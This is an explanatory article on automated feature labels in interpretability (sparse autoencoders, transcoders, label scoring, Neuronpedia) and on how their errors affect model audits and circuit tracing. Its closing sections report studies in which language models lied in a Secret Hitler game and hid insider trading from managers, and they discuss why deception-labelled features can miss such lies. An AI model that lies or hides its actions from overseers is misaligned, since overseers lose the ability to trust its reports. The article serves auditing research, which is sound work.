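# Reliance on automated feature labels in model auditing and circuit tracing

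## What feature labels are and where investigators read them

A feature label is a short, plain-language description of what one small piece of a language model's internal activity represents. A typical example is "Words related to American football positions". People can write labels, but usually a second language model writes them from passages of text on which that piece is most active. Labels come from interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by looking inside it. Researchers rely on them particularly when checking a model for behaviour that ordinary questioning would not reveal, and when reconstructing the steps by which a model reached an answer.

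### From neurons to features

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the token has a long list of numbers called its activations. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons that takes those numbers as input and adds new ones to them. Studying the model one neuron at a time usually works poorly because a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning it fires on several unrelated things.

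The problem can look better or worse depending on which activations one examines. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested how easily the texts that activate a unit can be told apart from other texts. Single neurons did about as well as features from a learned dictionary on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the texts were sampled from the whole range of activation. Labels are often based on the strongest activations, where even a unit without one clear meaning can appear to have one.

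The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early demonstration, split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

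A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but imitates what the MLP computes. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write its two steps as follows:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here x is the list of activations going into the MLP. The first line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant, and sets every negative result to zero (that is all ReLU does). Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and on any given token most entries are zero. The second line is the decoder, which turns the few active features back into an output. Row i of the encoder matrix therefore fixes what feature i responds to, and column i of the decoder matrix fixes what it adds. Training looks for weights that minimise

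$$\lVert MLP(x) - TC(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term penalises errors in imitating the MLP, and the right-hand term penalises feature activity so that few features fire at once. λ sets the balance between the two terms. For an SAE, x replaces MLP(x) in the left-hand term, because an SAE is trained to reproduce its own input.

Training does not label features, and there are far too many for people to work out what each one means. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each, and every layer has its own transcoder. At an illustrative one minute per feature, a single layer would take a person about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a public release from Google, supplies SAEs and transcoders for every layer and sublayer of five models. When people do read features by hand, they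 read samples. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

### Making a label

The standard procedure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label the neurons of its much smaller predecessor GPT-2. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), the researchers ran GPT-2 over 50,000 texts and, for each of its 307,200 neurons, picked out the 20 on which the neuron fired most strongly. GPT-4 then received those texts with the activations marked and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the work that the vast majority of the explanations scored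 poorly, although more than 1,000 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

Researchers kept using the method after those results, but applied it to features instead of neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source version for SAEs. The software first runs the model over 10 million tokens of web text and records where every feature fires. For each feature, it then selects 40 passages of 32 tokens, marks the tokens on which the feature was active, and lists the strength of each activation. The explainer, in this case Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, receives this material with instructions to describe the common pattern concisely, and its answer becomes the label. The reported cost is about $200 per million features.

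Some features fire too rarely in the sampled text to be labeled. In one SAE with 131,000 features per layer, about 15% did not fire on the 10 million tokens sampled, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. A different or larger sample would catch more of them, but the quality of a label would still be limited by the passages collected.

A label written from activating passages also describes only the encoder's side of a feature, meaning what activates it. Some features are easier to understand from the decoder's side, by the tokens they make the model more likely to produce next. Paulo and colleagues call these output features. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, gives an example from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The older labelling method described one feature as "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the explainer, but the token right after each activation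 peak was always the digit 8. Lin's newer method gives the explainer a list of those following tokens, and the resulting label was "say 8".

That method also gives the explainer the feature's top logits, meaning the tokens whose probability the feature raises most. These didn't help with "say 8", but they settled another case, where the old label mixed locations, political words and code, and the top logits were all cities. The explainer gets only 24 tokens around each peak, according to *np_max-act-logits*, Neuronpedia's settings page for the method, and Lin accepts that it may miss subtler patterns that run over longer texts.

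### Grading a label

A good label should be enough to predict where the feature fires. Researchers test this by having another language model, the scorer, make the predictions. The test has three common versions.

Simulation, introduced by Bills and colleagues, is the original method for scoring labels. The scorer takes a label and a passage and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose label concerned logical operators and conjunctions, "including simple addition". Given a sentence about the cost of a unit "plus installation and construction costs", the scorer correctly predicted activation on "plus" and nowhere else. The feature's simulation score was 0.73.

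In detection, the scorer only answers yes or no to whether each passage fits the label. The instructions that Paulo and colleagues give their scorer include a worked example with the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The right answer is yes for a passage on the "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" and no for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

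In fuzzing, the software marks some tokens in a passage and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. With the same football label, a mark on "tight end" is correct. Marks on "about" and "men" in a sentence about offensive line coaches are wrong, even though the sentence is about football.

Detection and fuzzing catch different faults. A label can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection if it names the right kind of word but omits the context in which the feature fires. A 2024 post by EleutherAI, the research group behind this software, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad and predicts activity in many places where there is none, while "stop after don't" is too narrow and misses the cases where "stop" follows "won't".

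As a baseline, Paulo and colleagues scored labels assigned to features at random. These had a median score of 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing, about what guessing would give. Labels from the real procedure had medians of 0.74 and 0.76, so with a typical label the scorer gets about three cases in four right.

The choice of passages shown to the explainer can change a label's detection score substantially, and sampling from the whole range of activation can raise or lower it. For one feature, the most strongly activating passages led to a label about buffers as things that separate or protect, which scored 0.74. Passages from the whole range led to a broader label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, which scored 0.93. For another feature, the strongest passages led to a label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while the wider sample led to a vague label about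 words near prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the explainer may have missed a simple pattern or there may be no simple pattern to find. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that the usual test makes it hard to separate the quality of the label from the interpretability of the feature. A high score doesn't guarantee an accurate label either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports high error rates even among the most confident of GPT-4's original neuron labels.

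Grading labels costs more than writing them. By Paulo and colleagues' figures, grading by detection with 100 passages per feature costs $588 per 100,000 features, while writing the labels costs roughly $20. This is probably one reason many labels in circulation have no score.

### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia, an open-source platform that Johnny Lin created, hosts a large public collection of these labels. Its *Introduction* describes it as a database of material from inside models and a set of free tools for testing ideas about them. By October 2026 its search covered 50 million features and other directions, according to its front page.

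Each feature on Neuronpedia has its own page, with the label at the top left. According to the site's guide, *SAE Features*, the page also shows the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses, the passages on which it fires most strongly, and some basic statistics. Users can type in their own text to see whether the feature fires on it. They can also vote on a label, add a rival one or leave a comment. Only some labels have a score, and clicking on the score shows how the scorer arrived at it.

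The page can also show where a label came from. One feature on Neuronpedia has the label "phrases related to website features and user engagement", with a note that GPT-4o mini wrote it using the older method. Another feature has two labels that can't both be good summaries, "website names" and a sentence describing it as a broad detector of common English words. On a third page, Neuronpedia appears to have stored the explainer's working notes, including lists of tokens and half-formed observations.

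### Audits and attribution graphs

A model audit is an investigation into whether a model has undesired behaviours or aims that it does not reveal when asked. Questioning the model is a weak method because its answers may mislead. Features offer a second source of information. An auditor can run the model on a suspicious conversation, list the features that fire, and look for labels that don't fit the conversation, such as one about concealment in the middle of a routine request. OpenAI described a similar aim in 2023, when it wrote that it eventually wanted to detect safety problems before and after deployment, but that its technique was still far from surfacing dishonesty. The auditor may be a person or an investigator agent, which is a language model that uses tools to carry out the audit by itself. Labels suit an agent well because they are already text.

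An attribution graph covers a single prompt. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, and its weighted edges estimate how much each feature contributed to others and to the output. In the simplest case that Dunefsky and colleagues treat, two transcoder features on the same token, the weight is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder column and the later feature's encoder row. This calculation doesn't use labels, so the weights can be correct even when someone's interpretation of the graph is wrong. But without labels, there would be nothing to interpret except connections between numbered features. Neuronpedia began generating these graphs on demand in 2025, and by Lin's account users had made almost 5,000 of them by mid-June. Users can read a feature's label by hovering over its node.

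### Where investigators read labels

Lin writes that labels let a user grasp a feature "without having to read its top activations or top logits", but adds that they often fail. Nobody seems to have counted how often investigators read the activating passages anyway, so we have to infer normal practice from the tools and published procedures. This practice varies a good deal across the four points at which an investigation uses labels.

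Investigators first use labels to choose which features to inspect. Neuronpedia's search can rank features by how close their label text is in meaning to a query such as "deception". An auditor will normally open only the pages of the best matches, leaving the evidence for other features unread. If a feature that tracks deception has a label about formal verbs, it won't appear in the results, and the auditor won't be able to tell from them that it is missing. Neuronpedia also lets users run a text through the model and collect the features that fire on it, which needs no labels. But this returns so many features that the auditor is soon reading labels to get through the list. With 50 active features per token, a 500-token conversation gives 25,000 activations in a single layer (illustrative figures again, with many repeats among them).

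The investigator next filters out the many active features that have to do with punctuation, common function words or position in the text. The quick way is to read the labels, which a language model can do. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the neurons behind expressions of distress in a Gemma model, they used Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to narrow the candidates to those that corresponded to apology and distress. Investigators normally don't examine what such a filter removes, since the purpose of filtering is to avoid that work. It is also possible to filter on the evidence itself instead of the label. EleutherAI identified features that respond to a word regardless of context by placing the word among random tokens and checking whether the feature still fired. This method works for a few simple kinds of noise.

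The investigator then groups features that seem to play the same role. In an attribution graph, such a group is called a supernode and gets a single name. Someone who groups nodes by hand on Neuronpedia sees the labels and can click through to the passages, but doesn't have to. Automatic grouping can leave out the passages entirely. Willison (2023) quotes Bills and colleagues describing how they converted each neuron's label into a list of numbers representing its meaning, clustered the labels that lay close together, and asked GPT-4 to name each cluster. Because such a name summarises other labels, errors in those labels carry over into it.

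Finally, investigators use labels when they state their conclusion. In a finding such as "the model picked its rhyme before writing the line", the terms come from labels, or from names that somebody built out of labels. At least in published work, this is the stage where investigators are most likely to return to the evidence. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* interprets a feature from the inputs that activate it most, and often verifies the interpretation by intervening on the feature. Dunefsky and colleagues check a feature without using any passages, by calculating which vocabulary tokens would most directly activate it. For one feature in GPT-2, the top results were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", the endings of mostly Polish surnames. Checks like these take time, so investigators run them on the few features that the conclusion mentions and miss any that a bad label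 eliminated during the search or the filtering.

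## How often labels are wrong, and what their scores miss

An investigator who relies on labels without checking the evidence needs to know roughly how many are bad. One of the few direct counts comes from a LessWrong post by Parkhamchuk and Payne, who did the work in a research mentoring programme in autumn 2025. They labelled the first 50 features of an SAE on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B with EleutherAI's Delphi software, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer. They then compared each label with a human-written explanation of the same feature.

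Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed at least one of five criteria. A label had to account for most of the feature's activations, be no longer than two short sentences, stay accurate on edge cases and weaker activations, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output.

With a sample of 50 features, the standard formula for a proportion gives a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 52%. The formula assumes a random sample, and these were the first features in the file, but that probably matters little because the numbering of features in an SAE is largely arbitrary. It matters more that all the features came from one layer of one small model, and that the count depends on the researchers' own judgement of what a good label is.

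### Labels that mislead and labels that are hard to read

Of the 19 failures, seven were labels that were too broad or too narrow, which Parkhamchuk and Payne call a lack of sensitivity. Another seven described the text that activates a feature when the feature was an output feature, better explained by the tokens it promotes. Two were factually wrong. One gave "short substrings" as the pattern for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u", and the other said a feature responds to the preposition "on" when that feature responds to television-related nouns.

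The last three labels were correct but nearly unusable. One was 89 words long and listed markers for days of the week and tokens for ranges of time, when "temporal information in formal event announcements" would have been enough. A label like this wastes the reader's time, and a person in a hurry may skip it, but it doesn't mislead anyone about the feature.

Without those three, 16 of the 50 labels could mislead (32%, with an interval of about 21% to 46%). Only two of the 50 were plainly false (4%, with an interval of about 1% to 13%). How much harm the other 14 would do depends on the question. An auditor looking for deception wouldn't be misled by a label that includes "stop" after "don't" but omits "stop" after "won't". But if the label for an output feature describes only the words before it, someone tracing how the model chose its next word would misunderstand what the feature does.

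### Why careful labels get low scores

Parkhamchuk and Payne's second experiment gives reason to doubt that detection and fuzzing scores help investigators find bad labels. The experiment compared labels for 27 features from three sources: the standard Delphi pipeline, an agent, and a group of interpretability researchers. The agent, again running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could fetch examples from the whole range of activation, write new texts to test its ideas, and steer the model. The researchers used Neuronpedia's pages, tried their own prompts, and also steered the model.

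The experts wrote their labels to meet the five criteria, including those about edge cases and effects on output, but their mean detection score was 58.0%, against 80.9% for the agent and 85.1% for the standard pipeline. On fuzzing, the mean scores were 58.9% for the experts, 76.5% for the agent and 78.8% for the pipeline. The experts had the best overall score on one of the 27 features, while the agent and the pipeline each had the best on 13.

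One of the 27 features fires on "so" in "so far". The pipeline labeled it "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The experts noticed that the feature also fires on "thus" in "thus far" and on "to" in "to date". Their label covered all three phrases and scored 59%.

The shorter label lost so little because it omits only the rarer phrases. Suppose that one activating passage in ten (an invented figure) contains "thus far" or "to date" and the rest contain "so far". In a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, a label that omits the rarer phrases loses at most five percentage points. The longer label's low score is harder to explain. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the qualifications confuse the scorer. Perhaps it applied the label loosely and accepted any passage containing "so" or "to", which would include much English prose and push the score towards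 50%.

Feature 11 in the same comparison is an output feature. The experts' label, "this feature anticipates the next token being related to applications", scored 55%, while the pipeline's label, which described the text on which the feature fires, scored 85.5%. To predict where the feature fires from the experts' label, a scorer has to guess which token the model was predicting. The pipeline's label is more useful for monitoring because it better predicts where the feature will fire, but the experts' label better explains what the feature contributes to an answer, despite its lower score.

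When labels are optimized for a score, they start to suit the scorer. The agent had a steering tool for finding output features but rarely used it, because the results didn't raise detection or fuzzing scores. On one feature, it tried 45 rewordings seeking a 2% gain, without investigating the feature further. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label did better than both the agent and the standard pipeline. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, thousands of times as much as ordinary labelling.

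### Whether the scorer or the feature is at fault

The experts' low scores have two possible explanations. The scorer may give careful labels low scores, in which case better labels exist but the test does not detect them. Or many features may have no clean description, so any accurate label would be long, qualified and difficult to apply.

Feature 7 is evidence that the scorer is at fault. The experts described it as responding to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and the description held up when they tested it by hand. Yet it scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, well below what guessing would give, so the scorer seems to have applied the label in reverse. A third score measures how similar a label's text is to the passages, without relying on a language model's yes-or-no answers. On that score, the experts got 85.9%, almost as high as the other two methods' 87.5%.

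The argument that low scores come from the features themselves rests on how scores vary from one feature to another. "Month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% on detection, while a similarly broad label, "function words in narrative text", scored 39% on a different feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne also measured how much of each feature's activity fell on its most common token. The best label from any method averaged 91.6% for features where that share was at least half, and 76.7% where it was under a tenth. Weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total, looked noisier than the strongest ones and often followed a different pattern, so no short phrase is likely to cover all of a feature's activity.

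Parkhamchuk and Payne take the results as weak evidence that the quality of the features is the limiting factor. This explains why diffuse features score badly under every method, but not why the experts did worse on the easy ones. On the five features with the most concentrated activity, the experts averaged 70.0%, against 89.5% for the pipeline and 91.6% for the agent. Those features evidently have a description that works, so the gap must come from the scorer or from the way the experts wrote. Five features are very few, but the pattern suggests that feature quality and these other causes each explain part of the results, for different features. A lower score than an automatic label's is therefore not enough reason to discard a careful hand-written label.

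### One score for several faults

Part of the trouble is that a single number stands for several different faults. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, replace it with four scores, each running from 0 to 1:

- Clarity is high if a language model, given only the label, can write texts that activate the feature more strongly than ordinary text does.
- Responsiveness is high if natural passages that contain the labelled concept activate the feature more strongly than passages that don't.
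- Purity is high if the feature's strong activations occur only on passages that contain the concept.
- Faithfulness is high if steering the feature makes the model produce more text about the concept.

They applied these measures to Neuronpedia's labels for 1,000 randomly chosen features from layer 20 of a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about 16,000 features. The mean scores were 0.43 for clarity, 0.67 for responsiveness, 0.60 for purity and 0.17 for faithfulness. In an SAE with four times as many features, mean clarity fell to 0.29. Scores varied widely between individual features.

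A label with low clarity and decent responsiveness is close to the right concept but not exact. For example, one feature fires on the idiom "under someone's belt", as in having experience, but its label is simply "belt". A language model asked to write about belts will write about clothing, and the feature won't fire. The natural passages that activate it do contain the word "belt", though, so a judge who reads them will accept the label. An auditor who checks labels only against the top-activating examples will make the same mistake.

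Puri and colleagues also looked at neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose labels already had simulation scores. The top 10% by simulation score were only slightly better than the whole sample on clarity and responsiveness and were worse on purity, so choosing the highest-scoring labels would not have given an investigator purer neurons. A label could predict a neuron's activity fairly well even though the neuron also responded strongly to other things.

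A stronger explainer improves labels slightly. When Puri and colleagues wrote their own labels, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o raised mean clarity from 0.58 to 0.61 and purity from 0.70 to 0.73. Giving the explainer 50 passages instead of five raised clarity from 0.56 to 0.60. Better prompts and cleaner data helped more, since even the team's ordinary labels had a clarity of 0.57, compared with 0.43 for Neuronpedia's.

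### Features that fail to fire

A label can accurately describe the passages that activate a feature and still mislead, because the feature may not activate on other passages of the same kind. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on such passages. This is a property of the feature, whereas Parkhamchuk and Payne use "sensitivity" for labels that are too broad or too narrow.

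Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity without using labels. For each feature, they collected 15 short activating passages, ten of them from the strongest activations. They gave these to GPT-4.1 mini and asked it to write ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity was the fraction of new texts that activated it. In early trials, they also gave the model an automatic label, but the texts it then wrote were less likely to activate the feature. They attributed this to labels that were too general and imprecise.

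The main test used an SAE with about a million features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. Among 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed on at least half of the new texts, and 23 of those scored 0.2 or less. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite the study as finding that the majority of interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but these figures don't support that.

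To check whether GPT-4.1 mini had written bad examples, Tian and colleagues showed people 102 texts alongside passages that activate the feature, without revealing where each text came from. The readers rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real passages, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it. They judged only one of the 62 failed texts to be unrelated.

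The 6% figure probably doesn't apply to all features. The researchers started with 10,000 features and kept 2,061, dropping those that fired too rarely and those that stopped firing when a passage was cut short. They acknowledge that this filtering may favour simpler features. Average sensitivity also declined as SAEs got wider. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, where a general feature stops firing on some cases because a more specific feature has taken them over. For instance, a mathematics feature may not fire on algebra if the SAE has a separate algebra feature.

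This weakens any conclusion an auditor draws from a feature not firing. Even if "harmful requests" is a good label for a feature, a conversation on which the feature doesn't fire may still contain a harmful request.

### Other wordings, languages and scripts

The gap is larger when the text is in a language the model has seen less often. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma 3 27B with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so Karne could change the script without changing the words. He also had Claude Opus 4.6 reword each sentence, and native speakers checked and corrected the results.

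He chose features that fired on both an original English sentence and a reworded Russian version, then kept those whose labels described a topic or meaning. If such a label is reliable, the feature should fire on every version of the sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it didn't.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
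| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, the features failed to fire about four times as often on Serbian text, averaged across its two scripts, as on reworded English. On unrelated sentences they failed to fire in 77% to 96% of cases, so they do track something in the content. These figures use labels from Claude Sonnet, and labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave similar results.

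Some of the difference between languages comes from the study's design. Karne picked features because they fired in English and Russian, which gives those languages an advantage, so he describes the gaps between languages as upper bounds. He also recorded only the features active on the last token of each sentence. A feature that fired earlier but stopped before the end counts as a miss, and differences in word order can affect how often this happens. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts avoids both problems. The rates for the two scripts are about equal at layer 16, but at layer 53 the Cyrillic rate is 1.35 times the Latin rate, with an interval of 1.23 to 1.48.

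Karne suggests training data is the reason. English accounts for 40% to 45% of pages in a large public web crawl, Russian for 6% to 7%, and Serbian for about 0.25%, most of it probably in Latin script. The miss rates follow the same order, although he has no direct evidence about what Gemma's training data contained.

He also read 60 of the missed cases by hand. In 92% of them, the label fitted the feature's top-activating examples at least partly, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences on which the feature had failed to fire. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. In cases like that, the label didn't fully explain why the feature fires in any language. The miss rates therefore reflect both features that lose a concept in Serbian and labels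 that captured only part of the concept. The 58% is a rough figure because he was the only reader and could see which script each case came from.

An auditor reviewing multilingual conversations might confirm on English text that a feature tracks deception, then mistakenly treat its inactivity on Serbian text as evidence that the text contains no deception.

### Many features with the same label

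Even an accurate label may not identify a feature, because other features can have the same label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured how often this happens in a public collection of 722 features from the models Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. People wrote the labels, which averaged about three words. There were 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", was used for 101 features.

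McCann expresses the loss in bits, where each bit is one yes-or-no question. If N features have labels, and the label a belongs to n_a of them, then the information that a label gives about which feature it belongs to is

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Identifying one feature among 722 takes 9.50 bits. After reading the label, 2.85 bits of uncertainty remain, equivalent to a choice among about seven features. The labels therefore supply 6.65 bits, or 70% of what is needed. The label "plural nouns" alone accounts for roughly a third of the remaining uncertainty.

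These numbers exaggerate the problem for most investigators. The collection spans two models and many layers, and nobody working on layer 12 of Gemma will confuse its features with Pythia's. Many of the labelled features also concern grammatical number, so they resemble one another more than randomly selected features would. But some features at the same site in a model also share a label. Ten features at one site are labelled "she", and nine at another are labelled "promotes plural verb forms". An investigator who searches for either label there can't choose between the results without reading more.

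Standard scoring doesn't reveal when several features share a label, because the non-activating passages in a detection test rarely include ones that activate a close neighbour. "Plural nouns" could score 0.95 on each of many features. McCann also gives a formal proof that two features with the same label and identical firing on the test passages must get the same score, but this is close to true by definition, and the practical argument about which passages the test includes is stronger. He proposes showing the scorer one passage that activates only the feature and another that activates only its neighbour, then asking which fits the label better. A label that suits both equally would score about 0.5. He hasn't yet run this test. He expects features to share automatic labels at least as often as human ones, which is plausible but also untested.

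### Labels that miss the effect on output

Seven of the labels in the 50-feature check failed because they left out what the feature does to the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of failure on thousands of features. One feature they describe fires mainly on sentences about business and competition, but when they amplified it, the model produced more text about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature promotes "war" in settings such as trade wars and bidding wars. A label based on the activating text would mention only business and competition.

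The researchers gave every label two tests. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first five had the higher mean activation. In the output test, they generated text from the model with the feature amplified, then did the same for two other features picked at random. A judge model saw the label and the three sets of text and had to choose the set that matched the label, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

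They compared ordinary labels, which are based on top-activating examples, with labels from two output-based methods. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores, then gives the explainer the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. TokenChange amplifies the feature on a few texts and records which tokens' scores change most. The pass rates for SAE features from the main stream of activations in Gemma 2 2B were as follows:

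| Basis of the label | Input test (%) | Output test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 56.6 | 49.2 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 | 56.5 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 | 54.9 |
| Best combination | 67.0 | 66.9 |

Labels do better on the test that matches what they describe, either a feature's input or its output, and combining both kinds beats any single method. Giving the explainer all the raw evidence worked better for the input test, while joining the finished labels end to end worked better for the output test. The researchers describe the output test as fairly noisy. Methods based on vocabulary also can't easily describe features that are hard to put into words, such as ones that track position in a text.

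The researchers read and compared two labels for each of 100 features, one based on activating text and the other on VocabProj. All the labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, as in the war example. In another 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label, and in 13% there was no clear relation. So even among labels that had passed, the input label often described only part of the feature.

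*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) similarly separates input features from output features, and warns that people who ignore the difference often choose poor features for steering. The difference also matters when reading a graph, where a feature near the output is usually important because of what it promotes.

### An error rate to work with

A reasonable estimate is that one in three ordinary, unchecked labels misleads in some respect, though the 50-feature check is consistent with anything from one in five to nearly one in two. A larger share of ordinary labels, 43%, failed Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test, but some of those labels may be good. A label also fails that test when its feature doesn't fire on any of the ten sentences, and the sensitivity results show that this can happen to a feature with a good label. Labels that are completely wrong seem to be much rarer, perhaps one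 in 25.

A high detection score makes it less likely that a label is outright wrong, but it is little help with output features. For example, the pipeline's label for feature 11 scored 85.5% and still left out the feature's role. About one feature in seven was of this kind in the 50-feature check, so anyone interpreting features close to the model's answer should expect to find several. The table lists the types of error and the steps of an investigation where each is likely to do the most harm. The rates come from different models and tests, so they can't be added together.

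| Type of error | Example | Measured rate | Where it does most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label too broad or too narrow | "belt" for "under someone's belt" | 7 of 50 labels | Search, because a query for the real concept doesn't find the feature |
| Output role missing | Business competition, for a feature that promotes "war" | 7 of 50 labels | Grouping graph nodes and stating how the model reached its answer |
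| Factually wrong | "short substrings" for tokens ending in "u" | 2 of 50 labels | Search and filtering, where the investigator rarely opens the evidence |
| Correct but unreadable | An 89-word list of days and times | 3 of 50 labels | Filtering, mainly through lost time |
| Feature doesn't fire on similar text | A mathematics feature that is inactive on algebra | 82 of 1,347 features with high-scoring labels | Concluding from an inactive feature that a concept is absent |
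| Label less reliable in another language or script | A "political leaders" feature that misses a sentence in Serbian Cyrillic | At layer 53, 7.3% missed in reworded English and 34.6% in Serbian Cyrillic | Searching and clearing conversations in less common languages |
| Several features share a label | "plural nouns" on 101 features | 82.1% of features in one human-labelled collection | Grouping, and any conclusion that refers to a feature only by its label |

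## Searching an audited model for suspicious features

An auditor who suspects that a model is hiding something has tens of thousands of features to choose from, and time to examine perhaps a few dozen. One way to choose is label search, which means looking for labels that mention a worrying concept, such as deception, and opening the features that match. The other is difference ranking. The auditor runs the model under two conditions, or at two stages of its training, and ranks the features by how much their activity differs. In the simplest version, the score of feature i is

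$$d_i = \bar z_i^{A} - \bar z_i^{B}$$

where each term on the right is the feature's mean activation over the texts from one condition. The auditor then reads the labels of the features with the largest scores, positive or negative.

A search for "deception" misses a feature that tracks lying if its label is, say, "formal declarations". If the auditor instead ranks features by how differently they activate on lies and honest answers, the feature should appear near the top whatever its label. The auditor may still skip it after reading the label, but that mistake is easier to recover from because the feature is on the list and a more careful reader can check the passages that activate it.

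Suppose that another feature is labeled "deception" but fires on courtroom scenes. A search for "deception" will return it among the first results. If it fires during the audit, the auditor has a false lead, which reading the passages should expose. If it doesn't fire, the auditor may conclude that the model is being honest, and will have no activity to inspect that could correct the mistake. In a ranking, this feature appears only if one set of texts contains more courtroom scenes than the other.

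Some features, such as those that never fire on the web text sampled for labelling, have no label. Label search can't find these features, but difference ranking can if they fire during the audit.

To rank features, the auditor needs two sets of texts that differ in the suspected behaviour, so they must already have examples of it or a good guess about when it occurs. Other differences between the sets, such as topic, length or formatting, also push features up the list, and the quickest way to separate these features from the relevant ones is to read the labels.

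### A label search for deception

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tried label search on models that were lying in a scenario adapted from the party game Secret Hitler. The model receives the rules, a scripted history of five rounds, and the role of secret leader of the Fascist side. In the sixth round, other players ask it directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist, and an honest answer would probably lose the game. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the prompt opens with an instruction to play ruthlessly to win. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

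They then examined lies with Gemma Scope, Google's earlier collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. They searched the labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "falsehood" and checked whether the matching features fired. The features labeled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. Only "secrecy in interactions" fired reliably. The researchers saw the same pattern in selected examples from an earlier experiment, in which a model playing a stock trader hid its use of insider information from its managers.

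The paper reports that features labelled as deception rarely fired while a model lied, but the evidence is thin. It gives no firing rates or count of the transcripts examined, and it doesn't compare the lies with honest answers in the same game. Without that comparison, the finding that the secrecy feature fired reliably during lies means little. The prompt is full of secret loyalties and hidden roles, so the feature might fire just as often when a model confesses. An appendix also describes two of the inactive features as "consistently flagged", which probably means that the keyword search kept returning them but could mean that they fired.

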